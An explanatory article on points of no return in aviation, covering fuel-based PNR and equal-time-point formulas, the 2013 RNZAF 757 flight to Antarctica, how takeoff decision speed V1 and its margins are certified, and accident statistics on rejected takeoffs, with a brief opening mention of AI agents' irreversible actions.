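# Decision speeds, abort modes and points of no return in safety-critical operations

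## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the last moment, or the last state, from which someone can still reach a given safe alternative. Pilots, spaceflight crews and surgeons all work with such points and try to determine them in advance, because there is little time to calculate when the moment comes. For a pilot taking off, the point is V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still stay within the certified distance. A crew on its way to orbit has several planned abort modes, each available for part of the ascent. A surgeon who has cut a duct can no longer choose an operation that requires it intact. People who build AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions such as sending a payment or deleting a file, now ask whether they can mark the points of no return in an agent's plan before the agent starts on it.

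The phrase comes from air navigation, where it meant the place on a route beyond which an aircraft no longer had enough fuel to return to the airfield it had left. It soon spread. John P. Marquand used it as the title of a 1949 novel about a New York banker, and in the 1954 film *The High and the Mighty* a navigator announces that the aircraft has just passed the point of no return.

### The fuel calculation

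Suppose an aircraft has fuel for E hours. It flies out at a ground speed O (its speed over the earth, wind included), turns round, and flies home at a ground speed H. If it turns after T hours it has covered a distance of O × T, and it has E − T hours left in which to cover the same distance again. At the last possible turning point the two distances are equal:

O × T = H × (E − T)

Moving the terms in T to one side gives T × (O + H) = E × H, and so

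T = E × H / (O + H)

The distance to the point is O × T. The length of the whole route does not enter into it. On the pilots' forum PPRuNe, ARGPILOT (2007) wanted a ready-made formula, and another member offered the equality instead, with 365 knots out, 480 knots home and eight and a half hours of fuel, adding that this was basic secondary school maths. (It comes to 4.83 hours.)

If E = 10 hours, O = 500 knots and H = 400 knots, then T = 4,000 / 900 = 4.44 hours, or about 4 hours 27 minutes. The point lies about 2,220 nautical miles out, and the flight home takes the remaining 5.56 hours.

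SKYbrary's *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, defines E as "safe endurance", which is the fuel at takeoff minus the minimum that must remain on arrival, all divided by the average hourly burn. The pilot James Albright, who prefers the name "point of safe return", wants enough fuel left for holding, an approach, a landing and a diversion. The value of E therefore depends on how much reserve the person calculating it wants for the return.

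### What moves the point

An aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots and a 50-knot tailwind on the way out has ground speeds of 500 knots outbound and 400 knots home. In still air, the same aircraft could fly out for five hours, covering 2,250 miles, before having to turn back. A 100-knot wind reduces that distance to about 2,140 miles. A steady wind along the route brings the point of no return closer to home whichever way it blows, because the aircraft spends longer flying against the wind than with it.

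A change after departure is more troublesome. If the headwind on the way home is 50 knots stronger than forecast, H falls to 350 and the point moves closer, to 4 hours 7 minutes and about 2,060 miles out. A crew 4 hours 15 minutes out that believed it had 12 minutes left would have passed the point eight minutes earlier without feeling any difference in the cockpit. ANAC's *PNR (1)*, a glossary entry from the Brazilian civil aviation agency, warns that the planned point does not account for changes in fuel consumption after departure, and that crews have to recalculate it in flight.

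Equipment failures also move the point of no return. For a return on one engine, SKYbrary gives a second formula, which divides the available fuel by the sum of the fuel burned per mile outbound and homebound. If the aircraft in the example burns 3,000 kilograms an hour, ten hours' fuel is 30,000 kilograms. At 6 kilograms a mile going out and 7.5 coming back, the formula gives the same 2,220 miles as before. But if the cabin loses pressure at the turn, the crew must descend and fly home at low altitude, where jet engines burn more fuel per mile. If the return takes 10 kilograms a mile, the point is only 1,875 miles out.

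If there is a second airfield on the route, 500 miles from the start, the aircraft can fly out for five hours, covering 2,500 miles, and use its other five hours to fly 2,000 miles back to that airfield. Between 2,220 and 2,500 miles out, it can no longer get home but can still land safely. In British planning guidance too, the airfield that defines the point of no return need not be the one the flight came from. The UK CAA's *AMC7 CAT.OP.MPA.182 Fuel or energy scheme* covers flights to "isolated" aerodromes. For a jet, an aerodrome is isolated if reaching the nearest adequate alternative would take more than two hours' worth of cruise fuel, including the final reserve. The operator works out two fuel loads and carries the larger. One is enough to reach the destination with two hours' fuel left. The other is enough to reach the point of no return and fly from there to an alternate airfield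 along the route, plus half an hour of holding fuel.

### When the point matters

Barry Schiff wrote in AOPA's *Proficient Pilot* column in 2021 that the point of no return "has no practical meaning in civil aviation". By the time an airliner gets there, it is usually much closer to its destination than to its departure airport, so the crew would have little reason to turn back. Schiff prefers to know the equal time point, from which going on takes as long as going back. Code7700, a site for professional pilots, gives its distance from departure as D × H / (O + H), where D is the length of the route, O is now the speed for carrying on and H is the speed for returning. In an example from Bob Tait's Aviation Theory School's *VFR [Day] Study Guide*, a 350-mile leg with 160 knots onward and 200 knots home has its equal time point at 194 miles, upwind of halfway.

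Fuel does not appear in that formula. It compares the time needed to go on with the time needed to turn back, assuming both are possible, whereas the point of no return is where turning back stops being possible. If the aircraft with ten hours' fuel were bound for an airfield 3,000 miles away, its equal time point would be at about 1,330 miles. For nearly 900 miles after that, the crew could still go home but usually wouldn't want to, because going on would be quicker.

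Schiff allows one exception, bad weather ahead, and crews flying to a remote airfield with nowhere else to land nearby have to plan for it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching* describes an air ambulance jet whose crew reached Norfolk Island at night in November 2009, found low cloud, and had too little fuel to go anywhere else. The crew ditched in the sea after four failed approaches. UK CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.246 Meteorological conditions*, in the wording in force since 30 October 2025, allows the commander of a flight to an isolated aerodrome to continue past the point of no return only if the weather expected on arrival meets the landing minima. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.105 Specification of isolated aerodromes* gives the purpose as preserving "a safe-landing option".

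A crew can follow a rule of that kind properly and still be committed to a destination where the weather has turned bad. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *RNZAF Boeing 757, NZ7571, landing below published minima* (2014) describes the best-documented case. On 7 October 2013 a Royal New Zealand Air Force Boeing 757 left Christchurch for Pegasus Field, an ice runway in Antarctica, with 130 people on board and not enough fuel to get there and back. The crew had calculated two points of no return. The first, which the aircraft passed at 12:44, assumed a loss of cabin pressure and a return at low level, where the aircraft burns more fuel. The second, passed at 13:25, assumed a normal return at cruising height. The forecast the crew received at 12:16 met the air force's criteria for continuing, and forecasters assured them by telephone that a fog bank near the field was shallow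 and moving away. At 13:45 the crew learned that fog had formed over the airfield. They tried an approach, held for nearly two hours, tried again, and landed without injuries on the third attempt after sighting the runway from about 110 feet.

### Aborting is not undoing

Aborting means giving up the goal and going to a safe state, which need not be the starting state. A pilot who stops on the runway is safe, but has hot brakes and less fuel than before. If the crew of the 757 had turned back at 13:25, they would have landed in Christchurch after roughly seven hours in the air, with most of their fuel gone and without reaching Antarctica. That would have been a successful abort, even though it would have reversed very little.

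Crews can also reverse an action without becoming any safer. When the pilots broke off their first approach, they climbed back to 5,000 feet and entered a holding pattern, which in a narrow sense undid the descent. But they now had less fuel, the same fog beneath them and nowhere else to go.

### The decision deadline comes earlier

The decision deadline is the latest time at which trouble can arise and still leave people time to notice it, decide and act before the point of no return. On the Antarctic flight, the first report of seriously worse weather went out at 13:32 and took 13 minutes to reach the crew. With that delay, and a guess of five minutes for a telephone call and a decision, a report had to go out by 13:07 to be of use before 13:25. Observers were reporting about every half hour, so fog that closed in just after one report might go unreported for thirty minutes. On these assumptions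 the deadline was 12:37, before the aircraft had reached even the earlier of its two points of no return. The crew could shorten the delay by telephoning McMurdo, and did so more than once.

The crew were probably caught out by the air force's weather criteria rather than by slow reporting. An observer at Pegasus Field told the investigators that low cloud had reached the airfield at 12:25, scattered at 300 feet, an hour before the last chance to turn back. The report issued at that time never reached the aircraft, but the Transport Accident Investigation Commission thought it would have been unlikely to change the crew's mind, because a similar one arrived at 12:57 and the crew went on after another reassuring call. The air force's criteria set a minimum height only for broken or overcast cloud, meaning cloud over at least five-eighths of the sky, so scattered cloud and distant fog below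 that height did not count.

### Physical limits and declared limits

Suppose the ten hours in the worked case exclude a one-hour reserve. If the crew were willing to burn the reserve too, the formula would put the point of no return at 4.89 hours and about 2,440 miles. This is the physical limit, and an aircraft that turned back there would arrive home with empty tanks. The 2,220-mile limit is a declared limit, which keeps the reserve intact. Most points of no return in use are declared limits. A 1980 aeronautical dictionary, cited in ANAC's *point of no return*, includes "a given safety margin of fuel" in its definition. A crew that passes a declared limit can still get home if it turns back by the physical limit, but it will use some of the fuel reserved for unexpected problems.

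The 757 reached a second declared limit on its approaches to land. The published procedure forbade descent below 360 feet unless the pilots could see the runway. The crew agreed on a new minimum of 100 feet, which still cleared the known obstacles, and went below 360 feet on the second and third approaches. The Commission found this the only reasonable option, since the alternative was to run out of fuel in the air. That judgment seems right, but the crew had to use up a safety margin because an earlier limit had failed to protect them.

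An organisation can also choose to change a declared limit. For the 757's trial flights to Antarctica, the air force had raised the minimum cloud base for passing the point of no return from 2,000 feet to 5,000. After two trials it judged the higher limit restrictive compared with other aircraft and operators, and went back to 2,000. The higher limit would probably not have kept this flight from passing the point of no return, because the 12:16 forecast predicted only scattered cloud at any height.

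### No return to what?

While the 757 was holding, a Canadian Twin Otter tried the same approach in the same fog, and its crew also failed to see the runway. The Twin Otter had skis, so it flew 17 kilometres to a snow airfield and landed there in clear conditions. Although the two aircraft were in the same place within minutes of each other, only the 757 was past a point of no return in any practical sense.

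The Transport Accident Investigation Commission accepted that the 757 might in theory have been able to divert to one of two other ice runways about 2,100 kilometres away, but it rejected the option. The crew had no weather reports or runway details for either site and no winds for the route. They would also have had to leave early, giving up the chance to wait for the fog to lift.

A crew can calculate a point of no return only from the airfields it knows about. In November 1993 a New Zealand air force Hercules was already committed to McMurdo when the weather there fell to near-whiteout. An Italian Hercules was flying about an hour ahead. The Italians had recently built an airstrip at Terra Nova Bay, close to the direct track from Christchurch, but had not yet given the runway data to other countries, so the New Zealand crew had not included it in their calculations. They followed the Italian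 aircraft there and landed safely.

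## How the takeoff decision speed is calculated

Crews work out the point of no return for a takeoff beforehand, as a speed called V1. They have no time to recalculate it during the takeoff roll, as a crew over the ocean can while fuel burns down, because an airliner that gains 4 knots a second reaches 150 knots in less than 38 seconds. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the length and altitude of the runway, and the air temperature. Crews get it from charts or an onboard computer, both of which rely on the manufacturer's flight tests.

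### Two limits in one speed

Section 1.2 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop within the certified distance. It also defines V1 as the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after an engine failure and reach a required height within the takeoff distance. The first action to stop can be applying the brakes, reducing thrust or raising the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and put more weight on the wheels.

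The European definition has almost the same wording. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, revised its takeoff standards jointly with its European counterparts, and its final rule, *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), aligned the two sets of airworthiness standards.

Past V1 the crew can no longer count on stopping, so the calculation has to ensure that the aircraft can continue the takeoff by that point.

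### The three distances

The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* sets out three distances, and the runway must be at least as long as the longest. The normal takeoff distance is the distance the aircraft needs to lift off and reach 35 feet with all engines running, plus 15 per cent. The accelerate-go distance is the distance needed to reach 35 feet at V2, the minimum safe speed for climbing away, if an engine fails at least one second before V1 and the pilot continues. The accelerate-stop distance is the distance needed to accelerate and then stop if an engine fails or another problem occurs at least one second before V1, and the pilot begins to stop at V1 with maximum wheel braking.

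Manufacturers are not allowed to count reverse thrust, in which the engines push air forwards to slow the aircraft, when they calculate the stopping distance on a dry runway. A crew that uses it therefore has some distance to spare. V1 is a declared limit that includes a margin, like a point of no return calculated to leave the fuel reserve untouched.

Take an aircraft with a V1 of 150 knots that accelerates at 4 knots a second and brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared, and ignore the time the pilot spends moving the controls. At a constant rate, the distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the rate. In metres and seconds, V1 is 77.17 and the acceleration is 2.058:

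distance to reach V1 = 77.17² / (2 × 2.058) = about 1,447 m

distance to stop = 77.17² / (2 × 3) = about 992 m

The total is 2,439 metres, and the aircraft has used nearly 60 per cent of it by the time it reaches V1.

Airlines cannot change the runway, so they usually work backwards from it to find the greatest weight that meets each of the three requirements, then use the lowest. A twin-engine aircraft loses half its thrust when an engine fails, so one of the two engine-failure distances usually limits its weight. A four-engine aircraft loses only a quarter, so the 15 per cent margin on a normal takeoff is more often the limit.

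### Balancing the stop against the continued takeoff

A lower V1 shortens the stop, because the aircraft brakes from a lower speed. It lengthens the continued takeoff, because the aircraft does more of its accelerating with an engine out. Suppose that the aircraft in the example gains only 1.6 knots a second after an engine failure, and that the two distances are equal at a V1 of 150 knots. Moving V1 by ten knots either way then has these effects:

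| V1 | Accelerate-stop distance | Accelerate-go distance | Longer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 knots | 2,125 m | 2,719 m | 2,719 m |
| 150 knots | 2,439 m | 2,439 m | 2,439 m |
| 160 knots | 2,775 m | 2,140 m | 2,775 m |

The balanced field length is the distance at which the accelerate-stop and accelerate-go distances are equal. It is generally the shortest runway from which the aircraft can take off at a given weight, since any other V1 makes one of the two distances longer. Crews typically receive the V1 that makes them equal.

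On a shorter runway of 2,300 metres, no V1 works, because the aircraft could stop from any speed up to about 146 knots but could continue after an engine failure only from about 155. A crew that lost an engine between those speeds could neither stop before the end of the runway nor reach a height of 35 feet by that point. The airline therefore has to make the aircraft lighter before departure. The FAA pointed out in 1998 that this usually means leaving passengers or cargo behind, because the route determines how much fuel the aircraft must carry.

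### The seconds in the calculation

Manufacturers start from VEF, the speed at which they assume the critical engine (the one whose loss has the worst effect) fails. VEF must be high enough for the pilot to keep the aircraft straight without that engine. *Takeoff speeds* (Section 25.107 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) requires V1 to be at least VEF plus the speed the aircraft gains before the pilot recognises the failure and takes the first action. Manufacturers time this delay in tests, but the test pilots know that a stop is coming, so manufacturers must allow at least one second, and more if the test pilots took longer.

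This interval puts the decision deadline at least one second before V1. In the example, a one-second interval puts the deadline at 146 knots for a problem that leaves all the engines running. If something goes wrong at 148 knots, the crew has only half a second to notice, decide and act before the aircraft reaches V1.

The first action only begins the stop, because the pilot has to apply the brakes, pull the thrust levers to idle and raise the speedbrakes. Test pilots typically do all three in a second or less, and the manufacturer averages at least six of their runs. Airline pilots have a harder job because they don't know whether they will have to stop or why. Section 25.109, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), therefore adds the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at V1. It also requires manufacturers to calculate the stop both with an engine failure and with all engines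 running, and to use the longer result.

In the example, the aircraft travels 154 metres, or about 506 feet, in two seconds at V1. This is consistent with the FAA's guide, which says the certified distance is typically 400 to 600 feet longer than the flight-test distance. The two-second allowance covers the time needed to move the controls, and the agency stresses that pilots should not treat it as extra time to decide.

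### A stop begun two seconds late

The FAA considers "decision speed" a misleading name for V1, although many people use it and SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* does too. A pilot who only begins to decide at V1 will act later, at a higher speed, and if the aircraft is at its limiting weight for the runway, "an overrun is virtually assured". The agency has the same objection to "engine failure recognition speed", another common name.

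If the pilot in the example acts two seconds late, the aircraft has reached 158 knots and travelled another 158 metres. Stopping from that speed takes 1,101 metres, and only 834 remain. The speed v at which it crosses the end of the runway comes from

v² = 2 × (a + b) × d

where a is the acceleration, b the braking rate and d the distance covered during the delay. The two rates add together because the aircraft was gaining speed over a stretch where it should have been losing it. With a at 2.058, b at 3 and d at 158 metres, v is 40 metres per second, or about 78 knots.

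With a one-second delay, the aircraft is still doing 55 knots at the end of the runway, and with a half-second delay it is doing 39. Halving the delay reduces the speed by only about 30 per cent because the speed varies with the square root of the distance lost. The two-second allowance would not keep the late crew on the runway either. Even if the runway were 154 metres longer and the controls took no time to move, the aircraft would run off the end at about 51 knots.

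The FAA's guide charts the same relationship for a large, heavy jet, plotting the speed above V1 at which the crew begins to stop against the lowest speed at which the aircraft could then cross the runway end. The line assumes maximum braking throughout and controls moved within the certified time, but no reverse thrust. Judging by past accidents, the agency expects most real crews to do worse, which it shows by shading the area above the line. It estimates that a delay of a second or two uses several hundred feet of runway. In the example, one second uses about 430 feet and two seconds about 880.

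The guide's figures for continuing are much less alarming. If an engine fails two seconds before V1 instead of one, and the crew continues the takeoff from a runway that is only just long enough, the aircraft crosses the end at 15 to 30 feet instead of 35. With all engines running, it crosses at about 150 feet and 10 to 25 knots faster than V2. A crew that suspects an engine failure just past V1 therefore has good reason to continue if the aircraft can fly, because continuing may lose 5 to 20 feet of height, while stopping may take the aircraft off the runway at 90 miles an hour.

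### How the rule changed

US regulators established the principle in 1957 in regulation SR-422. They called V1 "the critical engine failure speed" and told manufacturers to allow for reasonable delays, but did not say where in the sequence the delays belonged. When certifying aircraft, the FAA treated V1 as the speed at which the pilot took the first action to stop. Manufacturers added one second between successive pilot actions, typically two seconds in all, and assumed that the aircraft did not slow down during that time.

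Amendment 25-42, in force from 1 March 1978, put the two seconds before the pilot's first action instead. The runway now had to be long enough for the aircraft to keep accelerating for two seconds beyond V1 and then stop. In the example, this requires 2,706 metres, 267 more than the basic distance. Under that rule, the crew that acted two seconds late would have stopped just in time.

The amendment applied only to aircraft types whose manufacturers sought certification after that date. Older types still in production could take off heavier from the same runway, and a major European manufacturer complained that this was unfair to its newer designs. The FAA also objected that the rule did not match pilot training, in which pilots learn that they must have begun to stop by V1.

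In 1998, Amendment 25-92 replaced the two seconds of acceleration with the current two seconds at a steady V1. This shortens the runway needed in the example by 113 metres, though the FAA estimated the average reduction for real aircraft at only 150 feet, or 46 metres. The same rule required manufacturers to calculate stopping distances with fully worn brakes, which added an average of 150 feet for aircraft with typical steel brakes. Its new requirements for wet runways added an average of 220 feet on those runways.

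Pilots generally opposed the amendment unless the FAA also applied it to existing aircraft, and the Canadian and Dutch authorities took the same position. The FAA declined to extend it. Most opponents also thought that shortening the two-second allowance would reduce safety, and one submitted a study of how long pilots had taken to react in accidents. The FAA replied that the changes, taken together, were at least as safe as the old rule. This is plausible for wet runways and for aircraft with steel brakes. But carbon brakes usually work as well worn as new, so for aircraft fitted with them the amendment simply shortened the required distance on a dry runway.

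The FAA had also planned to add "takeoff decision speed" to its official definitions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, had asked for a clear definition of the term. Public commenters disagreed so much about its meaning that the FAA adopted the two-part definition instead.

The old name remained in use anyway. Lacagnina (2011), in *High Time to Redefine V1*, found it in recent publications by the FAA and by accident investigators in several countries. He blamed the official definition, which at 72 words is too long to use conveniently, and petitioned the FAA to adopt "takeoff action speed" or something similar. Two years later, the petition had attracted no comments. Lacagnina suspected that the old name contributes to accidents but offered no evidence. His proposed name does describe the calculation more accurately.

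### Fewer reasons to stop as the speed rises

In the last seconds before V1, a crew has little time to work out what a fault means, so airlines decide in advance which faults justify stopping. According to SKYbrary, most manufacturers divide the takeoff roll into two parts at 80 or 100 knots. The pilot monitoring the instruments calls out that speed, and the pilot flying must respond promptly. The exchange also confirms that both airspeed indicators agree and that the pilot flying has not fallen ill.

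Below the dividing speed, crews normally stop for any significant malfunction. Above it, they stop only for major ones, such as an engine failure or fire, or for something the captain judges to be as serious. Stopping is much easier at low speed. In the example, a crew that begins to stop at 100 knots comes to rest after 1,084 metres, less than halfway along a 2,439-metre runway. If the crew continues, the aircraft takes another twelve and a half seconds to go from 100 knots to V1, and each second adds to the distance it would need to stop.

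In many modern aircraft the warning system holds back less important alerts during the high-speed part of the roll to avoid distracting the crew. The right response to a burst tyre depends on speed. At low speed the crew should stop, but Airbus advises continuing after a single burst tyre if the speed is above V1 minus 20 knots and nothing suggests further damage. The aircraft has lost the braking of one wheel, and a hard stop may burst more tyres. A crew that takes off and returns to land has the whole runway in which to stop, whereas the FAA estimates that as little as 40 per cent may remain near V1.

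At V1 the monitoring pilot calls out "V1", and nobody has to reply "go". If neither pilot has called for a stop by then, the takeoff continues. After that, a crew should stop only if it has strong reason to believe that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. The crew can safely continue without a reply because the engines are already at takeoff thrust and continuing requires no immediate change, while stopping requires several quick actions. If crews needed spoken permission to continue, a late or missed reply would leave them undecided while the aircraft gained 4 knots every second.

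Captains can make the rule more explicit in the briefing before takeoff. The FAA's guide suggests telling the other pilot that if they are not sure of an engine failure by five knots before V1, the takeoff will continue and the captain will say so aloud. An airplane accelerating at 4 knots a second reaches that point 1.25 seconds before V1, which is close to the decision deadline in the calculation.

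If the monitoring pilot starts the V1 call at V1 and takes a second to finish, the aircraft has reached 154 knots by the time the other pilot has heard the whole call. One major US airline requires the call to be complete by V1, and the FAA praises the policy. But if the call comes much too early, the crew may commit to flying before the aircraft is fast enough to continue safely after an engine failure.

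### When the runway is longer than needed

Most airliners take off below their limiting weight and have runway to spare, so the two parts of the definition allow a range of speeds. With 2,720 metres of runway, the aircraft in the example could use any V1 between 140 and 158 knots, provided that V1 did not exceed the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. The FAA circular *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994) calls the ends of this range the minimum and maximum V1. With a V1 of 140 knots, a stop begun at that speed leaves nearly 600 metres of runway unused. With a V1 of 158 knots, a stop uses the whole runway, but an aircraft that loses an engine and continues will be higher at the end of the runway than with the lower V1.

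Crews can also gain stopping distance by taking off with more flap, which lowers the takeoff speeds. In an FAA example, a large twin-engine jet weighing 374,200 pounds on an 8,700-foot runway has no stopping distance to spare at flap setting 5. It has 850 feet to spare at setting 15 and 1,000 feet at setting 20, but the higher settings weaken the climb and use slightly more fuel.

Few airlines tell their crews how much spare runway they have or how it affects V1. The FAA therefore advises pilots to treat their given V1 as a limit, however much runway seems to remain. A crew given a V1 of 150 knots on the 2,720-metre runway could stop from 158 knots, so following the advice might lead it to take a faulty aircraft into the air unnecessarily. But the crew cannot work out its margin during the takeoff roll, and a burst tyre or a slippery patch near the far end could use it up. The advice seems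 sound, because most overruns after rejected takeoffs have happened on runways longer than the aircraft's weight required.

### When the runway is wet

Water reduces tyre grip, especially at high speed. In its proposal for the 1998 rule, the FAA treated braking force on a wet runway as half the dry value, averaged over the whole stop. If the aircraft in the example brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1,985 metres to stop from 150 knots instead of 992. To stop within the same 2,439 metres, it would have to begin braking at about 126 knots. But with V1 that low, it would need far more runway to continue the takeoff after an engine failure.

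For wet runways, the FAA lets manufacturers count reverse thrust when they calculate the stopping distance. It also requires an aircraft that continues its takeoff to reach only 15 feet, instead of 35, by the end of the takeoff distance, so the airline can use a lower V1 and crews make fewer high-speed stops. British rules had permitted the lower height for years without reported problems. But the FAA did not let airlines combine the lower height with credit for a clearway, an area beyond the runway over which the aircraft can finish its initial climb. With both, an aircraft might leave the ground almost at the end of the runway, with no runway to spare if there was standing water or the pilot was slow to raise the nose.

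## What accidents after rejected takeoffs show

The calculation of V1 gives a crew at least one second to notice a fault and begin to stop. Some crews have taken longer, and others have rejected the takeoff above V1 for a fault that would not have kept the aircraft from flying. Most of the figures on such takeoffs come from two collections of accident and incident reports, which have different criteria for including cases.

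### Ninety-seven overruns

The first collection, in the *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, covers Western-built jet airliners that ran off the end of the runway after a rejected takeoff between 1959 and 2003. The FAA and the industry found 97 cases in about 430 million takeoffs. Fifty-seven were accidents, which killed more than 400 people. The other 40 were serious incidents that would probably have been accidents if the ground beyond the runway had been more hazardous.

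Few pilots ever have to make a high-speed stop. The guide estimates that crews reject one takeoff in 3,000, so a long-haul pilot who makes eight departures a month will reject one about every thirty years. More than three-quarters of rejected takeoffs begin at 80 knots or less, and these almost never end in an accident. Only about 2 per cent begin above 120 knots, but they account for most of the overruns. These estimates imply roughly 2,900 stops from above 120 knots over the whole period. If nearly all the overruns were among them, about one such stop in thirty ended off the runway.

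Crews began the stop above V1 in 55 per cent of the 97 cases. According to training slides from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, they began it at or below V1 in another 25 per cent, and the speed is unknown in 21 per cent (figures are rounded). Where the speed is known, about 69 per cent of the stops began too late.

The crew acted in time in 25 per cent of the 97 overruns, so a late start does not explain those. The FAA attributes about 15 per cent of the 97 to poor stopping technique, chiefly late braking, speedbrakes left down, and full stopping effort only near the end. At least 32 per cent happened on wet or snowy runways, and for another 30 per cent nobody reported the surface condition.

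Engine trouble prompted only 21 per cent of the stops, and tyre or wheel trouble prompted about as many. Other crews stopped because of warning lights, vibration, difficulty steering, or an aircraft so badly loaded that the nose would not rise. In one accident, the copilot's side window opened at 154 knots, four knots above V1. The crew rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire.

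Most of these aircraft therefore had full thrust available. The FAA judges that in about 52 per cent of cases the aircraft could have continued the takeoff and landed at the same airport or another.

### The 1990 study and the training programme

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had already found much the same pattern. After three accidents in 1988, it reviewed the evidence on stops from 100 knots or more. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (1990) reported that tyre failures led to more of these stops than engine trouble did, yet simulator sessions almost always used an engine failure at V1. Some airlines also used exercises in which a pilot could perform the stop poorly and still have runway left, which could teach pilots that stopping is easier than it is. In older aircraft, false or unimportant warnings could still sound close to V1.

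The NTSB made nine recommendations in the letter, including that simulators reproduce the warnings and sensations of faults other than engine failures, and accurately show how little runway remains after a stop begun near V1. It also wanted the FAA to describe V1 as "the takeoff commitment speed".

Meanwhile, a joint task force of the FAA and the industry had begun its own study in 1989. Boeing then led the work on the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, a training package that includes the pilot guide and came out in 1993 with a video for crews. The package was meant to reduce accidents by improving pilots' decisions and how they carried them out.

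### Before and after 1993

*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examines whether the package had worked. This second collection contains 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008, involving commercial jets and turboprops worldwide that weighed at least 5,500 kilograms. In every case the crew began to stop after V1, even if they had decided to do so earlier. Nine out of ten aircraft could not stop on the runway.

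The two collections overlap because both include large Western jets that overran after late stops between 1980 and 2003, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. But van Es also included turboprops and smaller jets, which the first collection leaves out, and excluded every overrun that began with a stop at or below V1.

For each event, van Es recorded whether the decision to stop was correct. The counts in the table are whole numbers that fit the published percentages and total 135.

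| Decision to stop | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50.8% (32) | 44.4% (32) |
| Right | 33.3% (21) | 31.9% (23) |
| Unknown | 15.9% (10) | 23.6% (17) |
| All events | 63 | 72 |
| Wrong, as a share of known cases | 60.4% | 58.2% |

The figures give little reason to think that crews who stopped after 1993 judged better than those before. The share of wrong decisions fell from 51 to 44 per cent of all cases, but only from 60 to 58 per cent when the unknown cases are excluded. If all the unknown decisions were wrong, the share would have risen slightly, from 67 to 68 per cent.

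The faults behind the wrong decisions changed somewhat between the two periods. Engine trouble fell from half of the cases to 31 per cent, while tyre and wheel trouble rose from 16 to 25 per cent. Each period had 32 wrong decisions, so the difference is six fewer engine cases and three more tyre and wheel cases. Van Es could not explain the change, which may be due to chance.

An engine failure is simpler for pilots to deal with than most other faults, because they can look at the engine instruments, compare the speed with V1, and apply a rule they have practised. They have no instrument for judging whether a violent vibration means that the aircraft cannot fly. When a tyre burst during one takeoff from Frankfurt, the captain heard a bang and felt such severe shaking that he concluded the aircraft was unsafe. He managed to stop on the runway, and said later that he had never experienced so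 much vibration in an aircraft.

### Why the accident rate fell

The rate of these accidents and serious incidents per takeoff fell by about 25 per cent after 1993. The number of events rose from 63 to 72, so takeoffs must have increased by roughly half. Over the same years engines became more reliable, and tyres and maintenance may have improved as well. More aircraft also had systems that held back minor warnings during the takeoff roll. Any of these changes would have given crews fewer reasons to stop.

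The counts give a rough way to separate the explanations. Training should prevent wrong decisions to stop without reducing the number of right ones. But after adjusting for the growth in takeoffs, wrong decisions fell by about 34 per cent and right decisions by about 28 per cent. These similar falls suggest that part of the improvement came from aircraft having fewer problems, although the difference might be larger if the unknown cases could be classified.

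The change could also be due to chance. If we treat the events as independent and the traffic growth as exact, the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 47 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent.

Boeing was more confident. In Aviation Week's *Boeing Says Industry/FAA Efforts To Reduce Overrun Accidents Paying Off*, the company counted 22 overruns in the 1990s against 28 in the 1980s, despite nearly 50 per cent more takeoffs, so the rate per takeoff roughly halved. But the training package did not exist for the first three years of the 1990s, and better equipment could account for this fall too.

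A stronger test would compare airlines that had adopted the training with similar airlines that had not yet. All the large US airlines adopted it within a few years, while airlines elsewhere adopted parts of it, mainly through the big manufacturers. It was written for jets, so turboprop operators may not have used it. When van Es asked a few European airline pilots about it, their answers suggested that many pilots no longer knew of it.

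### What the accident reports leave out

To find out whether stopping just after V1 is more dangerous than continuing, an airline would need four numbers: how many crews stopped, how many of those came to harm, how many continued with a comparable fault, and how many of those came to harm. The accident collections provide part of the second number and very little of the other three.

In a wider survey of 1,732 aircraft that left the runway on takeoff or landing, van Es (2010), in *A Study of Runway Excursions from a European Perspective*, explains the general problem with long landings. Knowing how many overruns followed a long landing does not reveal the risk of landing long, unless one also knows how many long landings ended safely. The survey expresses the comparison as a ratio:

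risk ratio = (accidents with the factor / normal flights with it) / (accidents without it / normal flights without it)

A ratio of 4 means that the factor is associated with four times the risk, but it does not prove that the factor is the cause. For some factors, van Es could estimate the number of normal flights from airlines' flight recordings. Among takeoff overruns with known causes in the same survey, a stop begun after V1 was a factor in 29.6 per cent in Europe and 44.1 per cent elsewhere. In a separate review of 113 takeoff accidents, Flight Safety Foundation researchers also found that a stop begun after V1 was the factor most often cited. Late stops are therefore common among overruns, but these shares do not measure how likely a late stop is to end in one.

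The largest gap in the evidence is takeoffs that crews continued successfully. If a tyre bursts near V1 and the crew flies on, the result is usually a delay or a diversion and a normal landing, and the FAA says that hardly anyone outside the airline hears of it. The FAA also looked for airline flights in which the crew decided to go and the aircraft then proved unable to continue, and it found virtually none. This is good but not decisive evidence for continuing, because crews presumably continue more readily when a fault seems mild. The aircraft they took into the air may therefore have been in better condition than those they stopped.

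Some late stops also end well, and a collection restricted to overruns would leave them out. At Eindhoven in June 2010, the nose of a Boeing 737 began to lift on its own shortly after the captain had called V1 and then "rotate", the call to raise the nose. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer closed the thrust levers, the captain took over, and the aircraft stopped undamaged 500 metres before the end of a 3,000-metre runway.

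Voluntary reports from pilots could fill some of these gaps. But in a review of such reports on rejected takeoffs, the Flight Safety Foundation (1993) warned that they are not a random sample, that each usually gives one person's view, and that nobody checks them.

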